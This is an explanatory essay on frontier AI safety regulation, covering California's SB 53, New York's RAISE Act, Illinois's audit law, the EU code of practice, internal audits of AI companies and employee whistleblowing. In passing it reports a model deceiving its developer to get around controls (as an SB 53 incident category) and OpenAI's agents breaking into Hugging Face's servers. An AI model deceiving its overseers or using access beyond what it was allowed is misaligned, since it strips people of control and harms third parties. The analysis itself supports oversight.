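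The law is firmer about disclosure. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025 would probably break this rule today. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

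The rules on incidents leave a large gap. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it did not have to report the attack, even though this was one of the most serious known failures of control over an AI system.

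Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties. A $1 million fine is tiny for these companies, since Anthropic's contract for computing power from SpaceX costs that much about every 35 minutes. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. The office was building an AI accountability program at the time, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), and had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over Grok's sexual images.

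### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. She objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version replaced the original text with one that follows California's law closely, often word for word.

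New York's law differs from California's mostly in enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* assigns enforcement to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers fund the office, which can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. An office with its own funding can build up expertise, so New York's law may eventually be more effective than California's, despite their similar wording.

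Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The requirement resembles a license, but the office has no stated power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The statement lists the company's main owners and three people whom officials can contact. The law requires those three to handle inquiries but doesn't make them responsible for safety.

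### Illinois's audits and the federal challenge

Illinois went further on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed a law requiring large developers to hire independent auditors every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California also considered requiring audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have delayed them until 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the enacted version has no audit requirement.

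*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the Illinois auditors will check each company against its own framework. A company with a vague framework will therefore find the audit easier to pass.

The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws like these. Its executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge any that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order did not repeal any state law, and New York and Illinois both completed theirs afterwards. Congress could still override them, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law preempts it. Federal policy has been mixed, since the White House's SI Force has told developers to hire outside auditors.

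### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act is binding, but its rules for the most advanced models are general. Independent experts drafted a code of practice that shows companies one way to comply. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies that sign get simpler supervision, because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the code. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act. Even for companies that sign, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

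The code is much more specific than the American laws about who should be responsible for safety. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* separates four roles:

- A committee of the board, or a similar independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- The executives who run research and products manage the risks that their own work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and must not also run research or products.
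- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The code presumes that a company with all four has allocated responsibility properly, though a company may also do so in another way. OpenAI's Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, and Meta's Alexandr Wang both builds and approves models, so neither could fill the monitoring role. To benefit from the presumption, either company would have to give that role to someone else.

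Signatories also promise that their management bodies will check whether the people in these roles get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A testing team short of computing power could appeal to this promise, whereas OpenAI's Superalignment team had only the company's own pledge.

The AI Office receives much more information than the public does. Signatories normally give it an unredacted report on each model by the time they release it. They also keep technical records for at least ten years. If their model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, they must send the office an initial report within five days of learning this. This requirement would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face much more clearly than SB 53 does.

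On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. No fine or order against a frontier developer under these rules appears to be public so far. The Commission opened its investigation of Grok's sexual images in January under a different law, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. Amendments to the AI Act have postponed its rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but enforcement against frontier developers began on schedule.

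Enforcement will depend on staff who can understand the reports. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 people. They also worried that nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments.

### How internal audit would work

The code mentions internal audit without describing it in much detail. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the method that banks and listed companies already use. A chief audit executive leads the auditors and reports directly to the board. The auditors work separately from the product and safety teams, and their pay should not depend on launches. They go through five stages:

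1. They learn how the company works from its strategy, board papers and safety framework.
2. They list its main risks and rate each one by likelihood and impact.
3. They trace how each risk could lead to harm and identify the controls that should prevent it. If the risk is that a customer uses a model for cyberattacks, the controls include tests of its hacking ability, filters, monitoring and the decision to release it.
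4. The chief audit executive decides which controls to examine, usually over the next year, and the board approves the plan.
5. The auditors check whether each control is well designed and whether it works in practice. They report to management and the board, then return to see whether management has fixed the problems.

| | Safety team | Internal audit | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is this model dangerous, and are its safeguards good enough? | Do the company's controls work, and do staff follow them? | Does a particular model or safeguard perform as the company claims? |
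| Usually reports to | Management | The board | The company, and sometimes the public |
| Access | Works with the models directly | In principle, anything it needs | Whatever the company agrees to share |

Auditors at an AI company would need test results and system logs as well as interviews and policies. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit agency that had risk registers and incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but had left known security flaws unrepaired. Giving more people access to sensitive systems creates security risks of its own, so the proposal suggests secure rooms, limited sessions and different levels of access. It favors an audit chief inside the company who can bring in outside specialists, because a purely internal team may not appear independent.

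AI companies also change quickly. Major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit might not find a problem until three more have launched. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest automated checks for some controls, and reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

### An audit of one release

In the earlier hypothetical, the company's safety team asked for three weeks of testing and got eight days. The company's framework requires twelve tests before a release. The board's safety committee read that the model had "passed all completed tests" and let the launch go ahead.

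The auditors first write down what counts as finishing each test, so that nobody can lower the standard afterwards. Then they take the logs straight from the testing system instead of relying on the head of product's summary. Eleven tests finished before the launch, but the biological weapons test stopped after 180 of its 600 tasks.

Next they check that staff tested the same model that customers received. Every version of a model has a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In two of the eleven finished tests, the tested model's fingerprint doesn't match the released model's, because engineers retrained the model on the sixth day. So the company completed only nine of the twelve tests on the model it released.

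In interviews, the auditors learn that the safety team asked for more time and the head of product refused. They find nothing about this in the committee's papers. In their report, they rate the problem as high risk and recommend that the release system block any launch until the logs show all twelve tests complete on the final version. The committee could approve an exception, but only in writing. One executive becomes responsible for making the change by a fixed date, and the auditors check the next release.

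The auditors have shown the board that the company didn't know whether the model was dangerous. The safety team could not do this because its report went through the head of product. The auditors have not decided whether the model is dangerous, and it might have done well on the other 420 tasks. An outside evaluator hired to test the model's hacking ability would probably never have noticed the unfinished biological test.

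The finding could also have legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large developer that skips a test its framework requires may be breaking the law, and publicly claiming to have completed every test could be a separate violation. The directors would find it harder to argue that they relied in good faith on management's summary. An automatic check of the logs could have stopped the launch, but the audit came afterward, so it mainly protects users of the next model.

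### Employees as a check

Employees often know about a problem long before auditors or officials do. SB 53 protects people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

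This can matter a great deal because motives for a dismissal are hard to prove. But the protection came too late for Devin Kim, whom xAI dismissed two weeks before SB 53 became law. It might not have helped the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 either, because much of that dispute concerned their dealings with people outside OpenAI. The law does not list outside evaluators or journalists as recipients of protected disclosures. Most engineers outside safety work don't qualify for the special protection, though California's general whistleblower law may cover them.

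Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously. They must share these reports with officers and directors at least every quarter, but may withhold a report from an officer accused in it. In its June 2026 framework, xAI no longer promised to protect staff who reported breaches anonymously, but it still had a legal duty to provide an anonymous channel. Illinois adds its own confidential channels and whistleblower protections in 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Europe, people who work with AI developers can report violations directly to the AI Office through a secure European Commission tool.

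Employees can also act together in public. On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a one-sentence petition, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

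The petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that its signers included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed it, according to SmarterX. This support shows that the concern reached senior management. It also made signing fairly safe, so the petition is weak evidence that employees will oppose their own leaders. OpenAI's staff had more influence over their company in November 2023 because they threatened to leave, whereas the petition's signers made no threat.

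The petition may be more useful to leaders who want to slow down but fear losing to competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing belief that progress might soon require a slowdown, but that no company could risk one alone. An enforceable agreement would remove this obstacle for leaders who sincerely want to slow down, and would stop others from using it as an excuse.

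### Procedures without judgment

The main objection to these laws is that they can force a company to follow a procedure but not to exercise good judgment. An indifferent chief executive can publish a framework, appoint a risk officer, hold the required meetings and still approve a dangerous model. Writing the documents might also take staff time away from testing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard, under which a company should "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

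The laws may even encourage vagueness, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a framework with few firm promises is hard to break. xAI dropped its numerical limits after the law took effect. No public evidence shows that fear of penalties caused this, though a careful lawyer could well have recommended it. The EU code limits the problem by requiring a "state-of-the-art" framework, but companies still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

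Supporters can reply that written records let people hold leaders accountable later. In 2025 Ilya Sutskever still did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. A published summary of the model's assessment could have settled much of the argument quickly. SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires companies to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years. A chief executive who expects investigators to read about a decision later has a reason to choose one that is easier to defend.

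This reply is persuasive for repeated, moderate failures such as skipped tests, because a company caught once can be made to change before anything terrible happens. It is much less persuasive for a single catastrophe, because accountability would come too late. Records also help only if a few officials notice the problems in them, because both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests.

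The sponsors of these laws do not think the laws are enough. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the companies in September to agree on a common pace for AI development and let outsiders verify it. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Their proposal still depends on leaders volunteering, and laws are supposed to remove that dependence.

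### The laws and the four questions

These laws will give officials useful information, especially in Europe, but the companies will have prepared most of it themselves. Illinois's auditors could check it, and so could the AI Office through its own evaluations. How useful those checks are will depend on whether the auditors and the AI Office can see the original test results.

The AI Office has the most authority because it can order corrective measures as well as impose fines. California and New York can punish a company for breaking its framework, but neither state's law gives officials a clear power to halt a release. The conditions from the attorneys general give a committee that power at OpenAI, but they don't apply to other companies.

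A chief executive cannot repeal a law, so these rules are more durable than any company policy. Companies can still lobby to weaken them, and New York's governor changed the RAISE Act before it took effect. The frameworks that the state laws enforce are less durable than the laws, because companies can rewrite them at any time.

Of the two state laws, only SB 53 is in force so far, and it has changed what xAI published without any known penalty. It has not yet stopped a leader from doing something they badly wanted to do. California could make the law more likely to do so by requiring a board committee to approve any change that weakens a framework, and by tying fines to revenue as the EU does. The fines would probably matter more than the committee at xAI, because Musk can replace the directors.
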